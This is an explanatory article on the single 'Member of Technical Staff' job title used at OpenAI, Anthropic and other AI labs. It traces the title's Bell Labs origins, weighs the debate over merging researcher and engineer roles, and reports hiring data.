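# The single job title "Member of Technical Staff" at OpenAI and Anthropic

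## What the title means and where it came from

Member of Technical Staff, usually shortened to MTS, is a job title that OpenAI, Anthropic and several other artificial intelligence companies give to both researchers and engineers. It normally comes without a seniority qualifier such as "senior" or "principal", so a recent graduate and a scientist with twenty years of published work can have the same title. This practice, the single-title norm, is best known from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Some people in the field think it removes a harmful line between researchers and engineers. Others think the line is useful, or that the shared title only hides ranks. The phrase is much older than the AI companies. Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research and development arm of the American telephone monopoly, was using it as a job grade by the 1960s at the latest.

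### Function and level

Technical job titles usually show an outsider both function (the kind of work a person does, such as research or engineering) and level (an internal grade that sets pay and the employer's expectations). "Senior research engineer" indicates both, at least roughly, but "Member of Technical Staff" indicates neither.

A company can leave function and level out of a job title and still record them elsewhere. Microsoft AI's *Member of Technical Staff*, an advert for a machine learning post in California, lists the discipline as Software Engineering and the level as IC3, roughly the third grade for an "individual contributor", meaning someone who does not manage others. The typical US base salary for that grade is $100,600 to $199,000, with a higher range for the San Francisco and New York areas. The duties include pursuing a research agenda as well as testing and debugging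 code, so even the listed discipline is only a loose guide to the work.

The title does not show level, which is clearest when people join from top jobs at other companies. Peter Bailis was chief technology officer of Workday, a large maker of human resources software, before he became a member of technical staff at Anthropic in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Workday’s CTO traded his C-suite title for a technical staff role*. Jay (2026), in *Anthropic's New Headline for Andrej Karpathy*, reported that Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had put the same title on his X profile. On function, Mayne recalls in *How I Became OpenAI's First Prompt Engineer* that his job was to work out how best to instruct a language model, while his formal title was Member of Technical Staff, with "Creative Applications" in brackets after it.

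The title most often combines the roles of research scientist and research engineer. A research scientist produces new ideas and findings by choosing a question, designing experiments that could answer it, and writing up the result. Many research scientists have doctorates. A research engineer builds and runs the systems and experiments that research needs, such as software that spreads a training run over thousands of chips or tools that measure what a model can do. The two jobs overlap a good deal, because scientists struggle to test ideas in machine learning if they can't write code, and engineers may make a discovery when they work out why a training run keeps failing.

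Employers that keep the roles apart usually give each its own career ladder, a sequence of levels with written expectations for each. Managers compare a person's recent work with those expectations, and promotion brings a higher pay band and often a new word in the title. Research ladders tend to reward original findings and their influence on other researchers, while engineering ladders tend to reward hard systems that work reliably and that many colleagues depend on. The same work can therefore count for more on one ladder, and someone who wants to switch may have to interview again or accept a new grade. A company with a single title could have one ladder, two, or, in its early days, no real ladder, and the title doesn't show which.

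### The grade at Bell Labs

*Memories* (Noll, 2015) gives the fullest first-hand description of the Bell title. It is a personal history by an engineer and researcher who held the title at the laboratory's Murray Hill site in New Jersey for most of the 1960s. Bell Labs had more than 14,000 employees in 1965, far more than an AI company in its early years. About 6 percent worked in the formal Research Area, and most of the rest worked in development. The professional staff had four grades, from lowest to highest: Technical Aid, Senior Technical Aid, Associate Member of the Technical Staff, and Member of the Technical Staff. Machinists, glass blowers, drafting staff and secretaries had their own titles and levels.

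Bell Labs employed physicists, chemists, mathematicians, electrical engineers and psychologists, and its top grade covered both scientists and engineers, in research and in development. Bell also expected its MTSs to do their own laboratory work, including recording the data. According to Noll, this was so that the person responsible for an experiment would be there to notice anything odd in the results. Technicians generally served a whole department rather than a single scientist. AI labs now say they want similar researchers, who have the idea and also run the experiment.

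Noll does not name a specific degree that the grade required. Most MTSs in the Research Area had doctorates. One engineer describes a typical route in an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2015). He finished his PhD, joined Bell Labs in 1976 as a postdoctoral researcher to work on removing echoes from recorded speech, and then became a full-time member of technical staff. In Development, most engineers arrived with a bachelor's or master's degree. In the late 1950s and 1960s, the company put hundreds of new recruits a year through a two-year master's programme taught at Murray Hill by New York University faculty.

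People who joined Bell Labs in lower grades could find it hard to reach MTS. Millersville Archives' *Bell Telephone Laboratories and Further Education* describes the career of William Regitz, who joined as a technician in 1960. He worked on the memory of an early computerised telephone exchange and earned several patents. Bell Labs paid for him to study for a bachelor's degree at night at Monmouth College, and over seven years he rose to Associate Member. The next grade would have given him a wider choice of assignments and a paid year at graduate school. In 1967, shortly before his last semester, his manager told him he would not be promoted to it. Regitz concluded that the laboratory's attachment to degrees would always hold him back, and he left for the computer maker Honeywell.

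This is Regitz's account, and it doesn't include the manager's reasons. Regitz suspected that his choice of college had counted against him, though he later described this as his perception. The barrier wasn't absolute. A man who started at Bell Labs as a junior draftsman earned two engineering degrees and a master's in physics, and the company promoted him to the technical staff. Still, Regitz remained an associate despite years of inventive work on an important project and being months from graduating, so the title did mark a difference in rank.

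The ranks above MTS were supervisor, department head, director, executive director, vice president and president. Bell Labs also ranked the MTSs themselves every year. According to Noll, the department heads in a division met to rank all their MTSs by merit, and argued over the order before a director settled the final list. Managers divided that list into eight bands and compared it with a second list, ordered by salary. Someone who ranked high on merit but low on pay would get a large raise to close part of the gap. Noll handed in a list of his achievements each year and knew nothing about what followed until he got his raise. The company set each department's headcount in "equivalent MTS", with a technical aid counting as a fraction of one.

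At Bell Labs, the title marked one rung of the hierarchy, which scientists and engineers shared. It showed a person's level quite precisely but not their function, and the yearly ranking made the finer distinctions. The Labs still had some egalitarian customs. The president would call himself an MTS, nobody at Murray Hill had a reserved parking space in the 1960s, and only two men, the president and the vice president for research, went by "Doctor".

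Bell Labs later added a higher title, "Distinguished Member" of the technical staff. In Noll's account of the 1960s, MTS is the highest professional grade. Physics History Network's *AT & T Bell Laboratories*, a directory of the posts that physicists held there between 1984 and 1996, has many entries for the higher title. Susan Coppersmith, for example, was a postdoctoral member, then a member, then a distinguished member. The directory doesn't say when the higher title began, but John Weeks had held it by the time he left the staff in 1990, so it was introduced between the 1960s and 1990. Both titles remained in use after the telephone monopoly ended, and they appear in Physics History Network's *Bell Labs Innovations*, which covers the laboratory's years under Lucent Technologies, from 1996 to 2007.

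### The Xerox PARC story

Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders and now its president, explained why the company chose the title in a 2023 post on X. He wrote that the founders had not wanted to "bucket people into researchers and engineers", as Business Insider quoted him in *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role* (2026). Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, has also described the company's reasons.

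In Jay's retelling of the rest of Brockman's story, OpenAI's founders had spent a long time on titles when Alan Kay told them that Xerox PARC had used "Member of Technical Staff", and they liked it so much that they adopted it. Kay is a computer scientist who led a research group in the 1970s at PARC, the photocopier company's laboratory in Palo Alto. Jay's article is in Chinese and calls Brockman OpenAI's chief executive, which he has never been, so its wording is weak evidence of what Brockman wrote.

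Brockman clearly admired PARC. Around the time of OpenAI's launch, he told Business Insider, in *We talked to the tech chief of Elon Musk's new company*, that the laboratory had been an "inspiration" for OpenAI's organisation. In April 2016 he told High (2016), in *OpenAI Cofounder Greg Brockman Is Building The Xerox PARC Of AI*, that Kay was among his influences and that he hoped to foster a comparable laboratory. PARC was a natural model for a small research company. It had about 350 staff in the mid-1980s, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future*, while Bell Labs had employed roughly 25,000 before AT&T's breakup.

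Two people who worked at PARC during Kay's time there recorded a title other than "Member of Technical Staff". Richard Sweet, who wrote and maintained a compiler at PARC from 1972 to 1977, gives his post on his résumé as "Member, Research Staff". Larry Tesler, who developed cut, copy and paste there, lists "Research Staff" for 1973 to 1980 in his *CV*. IBM's research division used a similar title in the same years, "Research Staff Member". Decades later, PARC also had a "Principal Scientist", a title that indicates both function and seniority, according to InformIT's author profile *Bo Begole*.

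Neither CV supports the PARC precedent, though two CVs are a small sample and other people at PARC may have had different titles. OpenAI adopted the exact title used at Bell Labs. Most likely, Kay misremembered the 1970s, Brockman misremembered Kay's account, or the story changed in the retelling.

Kay may have remembered the arrangement correctly but the wording wrongly. Sweet spent his PARC years largely building software as a member of the research staff, so PARC's title covered work that others would call engineering. Xerox made its distinction between PARC and the division that turned such work into office products. When Sweet moved to that division in 1977, he became, in his own summary, "Development Staff (assorted titles)". His résumé does use the words "technical staff", but only as a loose description of his colleagues there. The difference in wording matters for Brockman's stated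 aim because "research staff" names a function and "technical staff" does not.

### How the title spread

Long before OpenAI, Silicon Valley firms used Bell's title much as Bell had, for the entry level of a career ladder. At Oracle and Salesforce, an engineer could rise from Member of Technical Staff to Senior Member, then Principal Member. OpenAI, which launched in December 2015, dropped those qualifiers but still referred to two kinds of staff. In its *Team update*, written when it had 45 people, the company was looking for "researchers and engineers".

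Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company uses the title in the same bare form. As of July 2025, its careers page, *Join the team*, stated that research and engineering hires "all share a single title". By November 2026 Anthropic had rewritten the page as *Shape how AI meets the world*, which still says that engineers do research and researchers do engineering but omits the sentence about the title. The omission is weak evidence of a change in practice, since Bailis and Karpathy both took the title at Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic's job adverts were never that uniform anyway. *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Agent Skills*, for example, includes both a function and a rank, because "staff" before "engineer" indicates seniority in the technology industry, usually a step above "senior", whereas in "technical staff" it just means the workforce.

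Other AI companies later adopted the title. Elon Musk's xAI was using it by November 2023, when Fortune (2023) listed Igor Babuschkin, a "member of xAI technical staff", among the company's executives. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati launched in 2025, also adopted it, as did Microsoft AI, which states the grade further down the job advert. The workforce-data firm Revelio Labs has since counted the people who hold the title.

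So many companies use the title that it has no agreed rank. PYMNTS's *Workday CTO Leaves for Anthropic as AI Tools Pressure Enterprise Software* associates it with senior technical work, which fits Bailis, Workday's former CTO. But Microsoft AI asks applicants for its machine learning post to have a bachelor's degree and two years of experience.

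## The case for removing the line between researchers and engineers

Brockman wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's founders chose the title because they did not want to sort staff into researchers and engineers. In a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew described the harm of sorting people this way and gave reasons that Brockman's short post leaves out. McGrew had led research at OpenAI under this practice, but he joined after the company adopted it and said only that he believed it was Brockman's idea.

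### Writing the code as part of the research

McGrew said that at Google Brain, a Google research group where many of OpenAI's founders had worked, people with doctorates were researchers, while software engineers handled data and turned ideas into running code. He said the researchers came to feel that they couldn't "get their hands dirty" with the code. McGrew thinks this made their research worse, because people who don't write the code can't understand how the system affects their results.

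McGrew's example is Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models and has no doctorate. From the beginning, Radford wrote his own code for scraping data from websites. McGrew credits Radford's success to looking closely at the data each time and asking what it made possible. Someone who reads raw web text might notice, for instance, that it contains translations and answered questions that a model could learn from. A colleague whose only task was to deliver a clean dataset might filter them out. McGrew also borrowed an analogy from the essayist Paul Graham, who compares this kind of work to painting, where the resistance of the medium shapes what the painter can make.

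The other half of McGrew's argument is about status. He said that the shared title gave OpenAI "a much more level playing field", which helped later, when some of its best researchers turned out not to have doctorates. He named Radford and Aditya Ramesh, and said that many of these people had learned their trade at OpenAI. A lab that reserved research for people with doctorates would have excluded them. But the wording of the title can't be what protects such people. William Regitz faced a similar barrier at Bell Labs, where he couldn't reach the grade of "Member of the Technical Staff".

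McGrew's point about writing code could be true whatever a company calls its staff. A shared title might make researchers more willing to write a scraper if they think of data work as someone else's job or as beneath them, though it wouldn't teach them how. Radford is weak evidence for this, since he seems to have been in the habit of doing such work already. McGrew came to OpenAI from the software company Palantir, so his account of Google Brain is probably second-hand.

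### Why large models strengthen the argument

Suppose a researcher thinks that a different mix of training text will make a model better at arithmetic. To find out, someone has to collect the text, remove duplicates, spread the training run over many chips, restart it when chips fail, and compare the finished model with an older one. If the new model is worse, the idea may be wrong, duplicates may have slipped through, or a bug may have fed some of the chips the same text twice. The person who ran the experiment is much better placed to tell these explanations apart, and will often learn something about the idea along the way.

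Brockman described the same difficulty in a conference interview that AI Engineer (2025) published. Ordinary software often stops with an error message when something goes wrong, but a bug anywhere in a training system may only make the model slightly worse, with no sign of where the fault is. Engineers usually rely on interfaces, the agreed boundaries between parts of a program. As long as a part behaves as agreed, nobody else needs to know how it works inside. Researchers can't trust an interface this way unless it is extremely reliable, so they feel responsible for understanding all the code behind it.

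Brockman saw these habits conflict on an early OpenAI project. People with engineering backgrounds wrote the code, then researchers argued with them over every line, and he could see that the project would make little progress. He began working on it himself, suggesting about five ideas at a time and happily letting a researcher reject four. He now tells engineers who join OpenAI to have "technical humility", which means assuming they are missing something until they understand why the system works as it does, and only then changing it.

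Knowing both fields can also reveal solutions that a specialist would miss. *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) repeats an example from the research engineer Akihiro Matsukawa. When many chips train one model, each calculates an adjustment from its own share of the data, and the chips then combine their adjustments. If this step is slow, an engineer might speed up the communication between chips, while a machine learning researcher might update the model less often and correct statistically for the delay. Updating less often could change what the model learns, whereas faster communication leaves the learning method unchanged. Matsukawa thinks the ability to weigh these options is what makes a research engineer valuable.

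Brockman's example of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the boom in deep learning, fits less well with a single role. He praised it as a combination of engineering and ideas, but the engineering came from one person and the idea of how to use it from another. Alex Krizhevsky had written very fast code for graphics chips, and others in his lab thought he was using it on a dataset that didn't matter. Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, saw that they should try it on ImageNet, a much more important test. The example is a good reason to value engineers as highly as researchers, but a weaker reason to expect everybody to do both jobs.

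Brockman also said that a lab never fully solves the relationship between research and engineering, and that OpenAI had run into basically the same problems as every other lab. If so, the single title didn't prevent those problems. He recalled that when OpenAI began, he had more or less expected scientists with PhDs to come up with ideas and test them. The argument from very large training runs is therefore probably a later justification for the title rather than the founders' original reason.

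### Anthropic's account of its own staff

McGrew thought that labs shouldn't draw the line. Anthropic went further in the July 2025 version of its careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, where it wrote that the boundary "has dissolved with the advent of large models". To reassure engineers who were thinking of applying, it promised them as much input into the company's direction as anyone else. As evidence, it said that all its papers had engineers as authors, often as first author, and that research and engineering hires shared one title. Anthropic used the title as a sign that engineers already had equal standing, and didn't claim that the title had produced it.

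By November 2026, Anthropic had cut the remark about the dissolved boundary and the sentence on the title, but it kept the claim about authorship and the promise of equal input. The Pixel Pioneers' *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026), a summary of remarks by the engineer who created the company's coding tool, still describes everyone at Anthropic as a Member of Technical Staff "by design".

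According to both versions of the careers page, about half of the technical staff have doctorates, and some employees never went to college. This supports McGrew's claim that a lab can recruit widely without requiring a doctorate. It doesn't show whether staff without doctorates choose research questions as often as those who have them.

The authorship claim is harder to check from outside, partly because a list of authors who are all Members of Technical Staff doesn't show which of them are engineers. A statement of what each author did is a better guide. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, a study Anthropic published in December 2025, includes one. Saffron Huang, the first of its seven authors, led the project, designed and carried out the surveys and interviews, analysed the data, plotted the figures and wrote the text. Kunal Handa contributed infrastructure for the interviews.

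Handa's credit fits the claim, because in some fields a person who supplied infrastructure would get only an acknowledgment. Huang both designed and carried out the study, which is the pattern McGrew recommends. But the study surveyed employees and didn't require anyone to train a model. The statement lists tasks, not jobs, so it doesn't establish that Handa is an engineer. One paper also can't confirm a claim about all papers. Even if the claim is true, engineers could be credited on every paper while researchers still chose what to study.

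### Mixed work under separate titles

If the title causes people to mix research and engineering, there should be less mixing at companies that keep separate titles. Piskala's position paper, the broadest survey of the subject, covers job adverts and public statements from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Piskala concludes that research scientists, research engineers, applied scientists and machine learning engineers now sit on a continuum and share many skills.

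Much of this overlap exists without a single title. Google DeepMind advertises for research engineers to help develop new algorithms as well as scale them up. One new research scientist at Meta reported that the interview was essentially a standard software engineering interview, and that the job was mainly writing backend software and tools. Piskala also lists breakthroughs that had both engineers and scientists as key contributors, including *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. That paper came out of Google, including Google Brain, which McGrew used as his example of a harmful split. A single title might still make such mixed work more common or less awkward.

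The paper is weaker evidence on Anthropic, because Piskala relies on the company's careers page. The paper and the page are therefore a single source for the claim that the boundary has dissolved, though they appear to be two. Piskala also reads the page too generously, writing that Anthropic tailors its interviews to find people who can contribute in several ways, when the company had tailored them to two distinct groups of candidates. Job adverts are similarly weak evidence, because they describe the person an employer hopes to hire, and Piskala concedes that such material can be "aspirational".

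Piskala's chart of skills shows that the roles overlap but differ in emphasis. Proposing new algorithms is a primary task for research scientists and something research engineers do "often". Publication is the scientists' main output, while research engineers are sometimes co-authors and machine learning engineers rarely are. Research scientists often delegate data pipelines, the systems that prepare and deliver training data, which is very close to the habit McGrew complained about. Piskala writes in the conclusion that blurring the boundary "has proven to be a competitive advantage", but states in the limitations section that the paper did not measure differences in outcomes between organisations. The paper supports the claim that the roles overlap, but does not show whether companies do better when they blur them further.

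Anthropic also still finds it useful to ask its staff how their work divides between research and engineering. Its *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for a 2025 study of employees, asked people to place their role on a five-point scale from "All research" to "All engineering", with an even split in the middle. The question doesn't show how people answered, but a scale is a reasonable way to describe staff who mix the two to different degrees, and it would make little sense if everyone did the same job.

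Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool, makes the most direct case that the title itself changes behaviour. As The Pixel Pioneers summarise it, when nobody has a role-specific title, people assume by default that everyone does everything, including product work, design, infrastructure and research. Cherny said that this "inverts this relationship between people", even when they don't yet know each other well. This is plausible, because an employee who meets a "research engineer" may decide not to bring up a research question, whereas an uninformative title means they have to ask what the person does. However, this is one insider's impression, and Anthropic also selects people who like working this way. Burleigh (2026) reported in *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for* that Cherny listed "generalists" first among the things it looks for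 in a hire. Hiring alone could therefore produce the mixing of roles, and the title could simply describe it.

### Coding agents

Since 2025, some people in the industry have had a further reason to expect the roles to merge: coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision. These agents make it easier for people to work outside their specialism, so a researcher can build a tool that once needed an engineer, and an engineer can try more experiments. Fortune (2026) quoted Cherny in February predicting that by the end of the year everyone would be a product manager and would code, and that the title "software engineer" would start to go away. In late November, Anthropic was still telling people with an engineering background to "apply as an engineer".

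Roles have merged further on Cherny's own team. According to WorkOS's *Key takeaways from Boris Cherny on building Claude Code* (2026), he described engineers who talk to users every day, analyse data and produce designs, as well as designers and a finance employee who write production code. He called this "the golden age of the generalist". Cherny helps to sell the tool he is praising, and most of the merging he describes is between engineering, design and product work; little of it involves research.

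Anthropic's 2025 study bears more directly on the line between research and engineering. The company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of staff using Claude Code, Cherny's tool. Staff estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. The team that does the first and largest stage of model training used Claude Code mostly to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments. Safety researchers used it to visualise their data. One employee who didn't know Linux or the code-tracking system Git very well left most infrastructure problems to Claude.

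The survey wasn't anonymous, and people with strong feelings about Claude may have been more likely to answer, so the benefits may be overstated. But the models available then were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the effect has probably grown.

Coding agents may also weaken McGrew's argument, even as they bring the roles together. McGrew wanted researchers to write their own code because they would learn from it. Someone who asks an agent for a data scraper gets the data without learning from writing the code. One Anthropic employee said in the study that debugging by hand means reading a lot of code and documentation that doesn't solve the immediate problem, but "you're building a model of how the system works", and that Claude now skips most of that. Others said they learned faster because they could test more ideas. A researcher with an agent could still read the data closely,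 as Radford did, but writing the code would no longer force them to.

AI coding tools also give companies less reason to limit a shared title to technical staff, since designers and finance employees can now write software too. And a shared title doesn't prevent a company from dividing the work. As of July 2026, LlamaIndex, which makes document-processing software, was advertising for a *Member of Technical Staff, Applied Research*. It wanted an "AI Research Engineer" who would use AI coding tools, write production-quality code, and "collaborate with engineering" to turn successful research prototypes into products.

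## The case for keeping the two roles distinct

In 2025 Elon Musk dropped the job title "researcher" at his company xAI, so that everyone would be an engineer. He was responding to a job listing that an employee, Aditya Gupta, had shared on X. Musk called separating researchers from engineers a "thinly-masked way of describing a two-tier engineering system". According to The Hans India's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun Warns Musk’s Plan to Merge Research*, he saw the research title as a holdover from academia. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, led the objections.

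LeCun answered Musk's complaint by saying that the two roles involve different work. Musk had some grounds for the complaint, because if two people do the same work, giving them different titles only ranks them. Piskala notes that research scientists and research engineers often both come up with ideas and implement them, and that the main difference may be bureaucratic, with scientists perhaps having higher rank or pay.

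### LeCun's reply

LeCun was mainly concerned with how companies judge their employees. He wrote on LinkedIn that a company that doesn't "evaluate researchers and engineers with different criteria" risks "killing breakthrough innovation". In his view, research looks for new principles over long periods, while engineering builds practical things on short deadlines. He therefore thought breakthroughs need teams with a long horizon and few constraints from managers and product development.

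In a May post on X, LeCun (2026) distinguished engineers from scientists by their methods. An engineer starts with a problem, tries several solutions and stops when one is good enough, because the aim is to ship a product. A scientist asks a new question, proposes several answers, compares them and writes up the result, and other scientists will sneer if the method is unsound. Suppose a model runs too slowly. An engineer might try three ways of compressing it and keep the first that meets the target speed. A scientist would want to know why one method beats the others. That takes many more experiments and may not make this product any faster, so a manager who looks only at the product would see those experiments as waste.

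LeCun qualified his claim in the same post, writing that both kinds of people can be called researchers, that many people can do both, and that "these are activities, not identities". Someone could accept all of this and still give everyone the same title, as long as managers know which activity they are judging.

LeCun's historical examples were Bell Labs, IBM Research and Xerox PARC. But Bell Labs gave scientists and engineers the same grade, and separated research from development by department. This supports giving research its own teams, but not separate titles.

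LeCun's worry applies more strongly to Musk's rule than to the title at OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk's rule classes research as engineering, which suggests that xAI will judge everyone as an engineer. "Member of Technical Staff" doesn't specify either role. xAI now uses both the neutral title and Musk's rule. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Frontiers of Deep Learning Scaling* (2026) includes the line "all xAI members are engineers".

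The job is plainly research. The new hire would look for a successor to next-token prediction, the training method behind today's language models, and could explore new architectures or models that keep learning. xAI wants "bold" ideas, fast iteration and "consistent and gradual improvement". The last is an odd standard for a search that might find nothing for a year. Musk's rule evidently didn't end exploratory work at xAI, though xAI doesn't say in the advert what happens to someone whose bold idea fails.

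### Judging work that usually fails

The general argument for separate criteria is that frequent reviews of shipped results discourage risky research. Suppose an employee can spend eighteen months either making three small improvements to the training software, which will almost certainly ship, or trying a new kind of model that has a one in ten chance of working but would be worth fifty such improvements. On average the new model is worth five small improvements, so the company should prefer it. But if managers review shipped results every six months, anyone who tries it will have nothing to show at the first two reviews and a 90 percent chance of nothing at the third. Most people would sensibly choose the software. A large enough reward for success could correct this, but only for employees who can tolerate the risk and expect to still be there when the work succeeds.

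Researchers and engineers also benefit from reviewers who understand their work. When an experiment fails, the idea may have been wrong or the test may have been poor, and it usually takes someone who knows the field to tell which. A manager who can't tell is likely to count papers or product launches instead. Some of engineers' best work prevents failures, and a panel of scientists could easily undervalue it because nobody sees a failure that didn't happen.

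One could reply that a company can use separate criteria under a single title, and can even set them for each project. In a February 2025 hiring post for Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, which works on severe risks from advanced AI, its leader Rohin Shah listed six goals for the year and guessed that the team would achieve four or five. For one of them, he would count the work as a success if it produced the evidence he wanted, even if that evidence proved useless for safety, unless the team should have foreseen this. This is a good way to judge research because it doesn't penalize researchers for dead ends they couldn't have foreseen, and the criteria depend on the project rather than on anyone's title.

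Shah also disagreed that a lab should mainly aim for breakthroughs. He preferred "roofshots", fairly obvious projects that need good execution, to "moonshots", and expected a steady run of them to achieve more, and sooner. If he is right, judging people on steady results does less harm than LeCun fears. However, Shah was describing safety research. Most of his team could choose their own topics if they could convince him and find collaborators, which is much more freedom than a product schedule would allow.

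Separate titles don't guarantee separate criteria. According to Piskala, Amazon judges its research scientists both on scientific inventiveness and on whether they can apply it to real products.

Probably the best argument for a separate title, as opposed to separate criteria, is that someone hired as a research scientist can point to the title when a new manager asks for six months of product work. A Member of Technical Staff would have to rely on a private understanding with the previous manager.

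The history of large language models doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI built its GPT models under a single title, so breakthroughs don't require separate titles. But the design those models are based on came from Google, which kept the roles apart, and LeCun stresses that most new products rest on science done two to twenty years earlier. The two companies also differed in many other ways, including money, computing power and the people they hired, so it's hard to tell how much the titles mattered.

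### Google DeepMind's two roles

Google DeepMind, which now includes the Google Brain group that McGrew criticised, still advertises separately for research scientists and research engineers. The table compares two of its job adverts. *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning, DeepMind* (2026) is for a team that trains AI systems by rewarding good results, and *Research Engineer, Multi Agent Learning, DeepMind* (2026) is for work on several AI systems learning together.

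| | Research scientist | Research engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum education | PhD in machine learning, or equivalent practical experience | Bachelor's degree in a technical field, or equivalent practical experience (PhD preferred) |
| Minimum experience | Two years implementing algorithms in research code | Five years of software development in Python or C++ |
| Publications | Must have contributed to peer-reviewed papers | Not a stated requirement |
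| New ideas | Proposes and pursues new research directions | Contributes to new algorithms and turns scientists' hypotheses into reliable code |
| Infrastructure | Builds and improves tools for large experiments | Builds and maintains simulation platforms and leads the engineering on complex projects |

The clearest difference is who chooses the question. The scientist proposes new directions, and the engineer works closely with scientists to make their ideas testable, though engineers also help create algorithms.

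The academic requirements are looser than the table might suggest. On the company's own job board, Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning* lists a PhD as preferred. A single submitted paper is enough for Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Language, DeepMind* (2026). The company also expects its reinforcement learning scientists to write code and run their own experiments from start to finish. McGrew complained about researchers who felt they couldn't touch the code, and these adverts describe a different job. A company can evidently keep two titles without keeping its scientists away from engineering.

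Google DeepMind sometimes doesn't separate the two roles at all. Its posting for *Research Scientist, Agent Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) is open to either a scientist or an engineer, despite the title. It requires at least a bachelor's or master's degree, and the person hired would both lead research from hypothesis to result and build reliable infrastructure.

Shah's safety team at Google DeepMind has moved further towards a single role. In February 2025 it invited separate applications from scientists and engineers. It didn't expect engineers to have a PhD, and accepted scientists without one if they could show comparable research skill. In a 2026 hiring post, the team wrote that it thinks of the role as "member of technical staff", with some people having more of an engineer or scientist "flavour". Researchers have to be fairly skilled engineers, but some of the engineering roles don't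 need an experienced researcher. The formal job title hasn't changed to match. Google DeepMind's July advert, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), accepts three years' experience in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research.

### Separate entrances at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has the opposite arrangement, with one official title but two ways to apply. In July 2025, it told applicants that the people it interviewed were "strongly bimodal" in both engineering and research experience. For example, many had a lot of research experience, many had little, and relatively few were in between. Anthropic said it had "necessarily" tailored its interviews to this, and that people with an engineering background would do much better if they applied as engineers. It has since removed the remark about bimodal experience but kept the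 advice.

The same page had said in 2025 that the boundary between research and engineering no longer existed. The two statements are compatible, because the 2025 statement describes the work inside the company and the other describes the people who apply. Universities and software companies still produce mostly different kinds of candidates, and a title given after hiring can't change that, so applicants still have to decide which kind they are.

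The function names in Anthropic's adverts are a poor guide to the jobs. *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens* has both roles in its title, but the text addresses the reader as a research engineer. Anthropic asks for significant software engineering experience and a wish to learn more about machine learning research, which would be an odd requirement for an established scientist. *Research Engineer, Pre-training* mentions only the engineer in its title, but the person hired would lead small research projects independently. The qualifications for this post include a master's degree or PhD, although the general conditions at the end require only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. Anthropic also wants applicants for it to see research and engineering as "two sides of the same coin". The sample projects for the two jobs are almost the same, and include comparing the efficiency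 of different model designs and spreading a training run over thousands of chips.

OpenAI also recruits by function. In September 2026, it listed 785 vacancies, none with a title beginning "Member of Technical Staff". Fifteen titles began with "Researcher", and fourteen named both research engineer and research scientist, sometimes as "RE/RS". Five named research engineer alone and two named research scientist alone. Eight more, all for the team that trains agents after their initial training, named a subject but no role, such as "Agent Post-Training, Context Research". OpenAI combines the two roles in its adverts more often than it separates them, though it advertises many other jobs as just "Software Engineer".

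Twelve of the fifteen "Researcher" vacancies were in OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, so people looking for safety work are especially likely to see that title. OpenAI uses it to cover a good deal of engineering, much as Musk used "engineer" to cover research. OpenAI describes its *Researcher, Alignment Science* post as "Research Engineer / Research Scientist" and asks for excellent programming as well as mathematical rigour. For *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, it accepts a background in research engineering, machine learning engineering or quantitative research, and doesn't require previous safety work.

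A new colleague can't tell from the shared title who was hired as an engineer, and an engineer who starts doing research doesn't need a different title to be taken seriously. But the labs still advertise jobs by function, and Anthropic still tells engineers to apply as engineers. LeCun cared most about whether managers judge a failed experiment and a finished product by the same standard, and a shared title doesn't settle that.

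## Hidden ranks, recruitment and careers

Sceptics of the single-title norm think it hides a hierarchy without removing it. A lab can still pay people with the same title differently and promote them at different speeds. The evidence that ranks still exist under the shared title is fairly good for Anthropic and thinner for OpenAI. Hidden ranks affect colleagues, rival employers and people deciding where to apply in different ways.

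### Who holds the title

*AI labs are giving everyone the same title. Does seniority still matter?* (Dunham, 2026) reports that the number of people in the US with the title "Member of Technical Staff" has risen by almost 50 percent since 2023. The figure comes from Caelan Wilkie-Rogers, an economic analyst at Revelio Labs, which gets its data from LinkedIn profiles and job adverts. People with the title make up 75 percent of staff at Thinking Machines Lab, about half at Reflection (another new lab), 33 percent at Anthropic and 30 percent at OpenAI. The labs recruited them from internships and entry-level jobs as well as mid-level and director posts.

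Wilkie-Rogers attributed part of the rise to hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic. Older firms such as Oracle also use the title, but add seniority qualifiers. The rise therefore doesn't show that many more companies have adopted it.

The percentages for each lab are shares of all employees, including lawyers and salespeople. Technical teams make up 56 percent of Anthropic's workforce, down from 61 percent, according to *Anthropic наймає досвічених співробітників та уникає молоді* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the company's own staffing study. If every holder of the title works in a technical team, about 59 percent of Anthropic's technical staff hold it, though some of the rest probably have it too and describe their job more specifically on LinkedIn. Thinking Machines Lab's much higher figure may mean only that a young lab has few employees outside research and engineering.

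LinkedIn profiles are also an unreliable record of the past. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared monthly versions of US profiles from 2020 to 2026 and found that 19.2 percent of users had rewritten the title or description of a job at least 60 days after leaving it. In technology the share was nearly one in three, and the median change came more than four years after the person had left.

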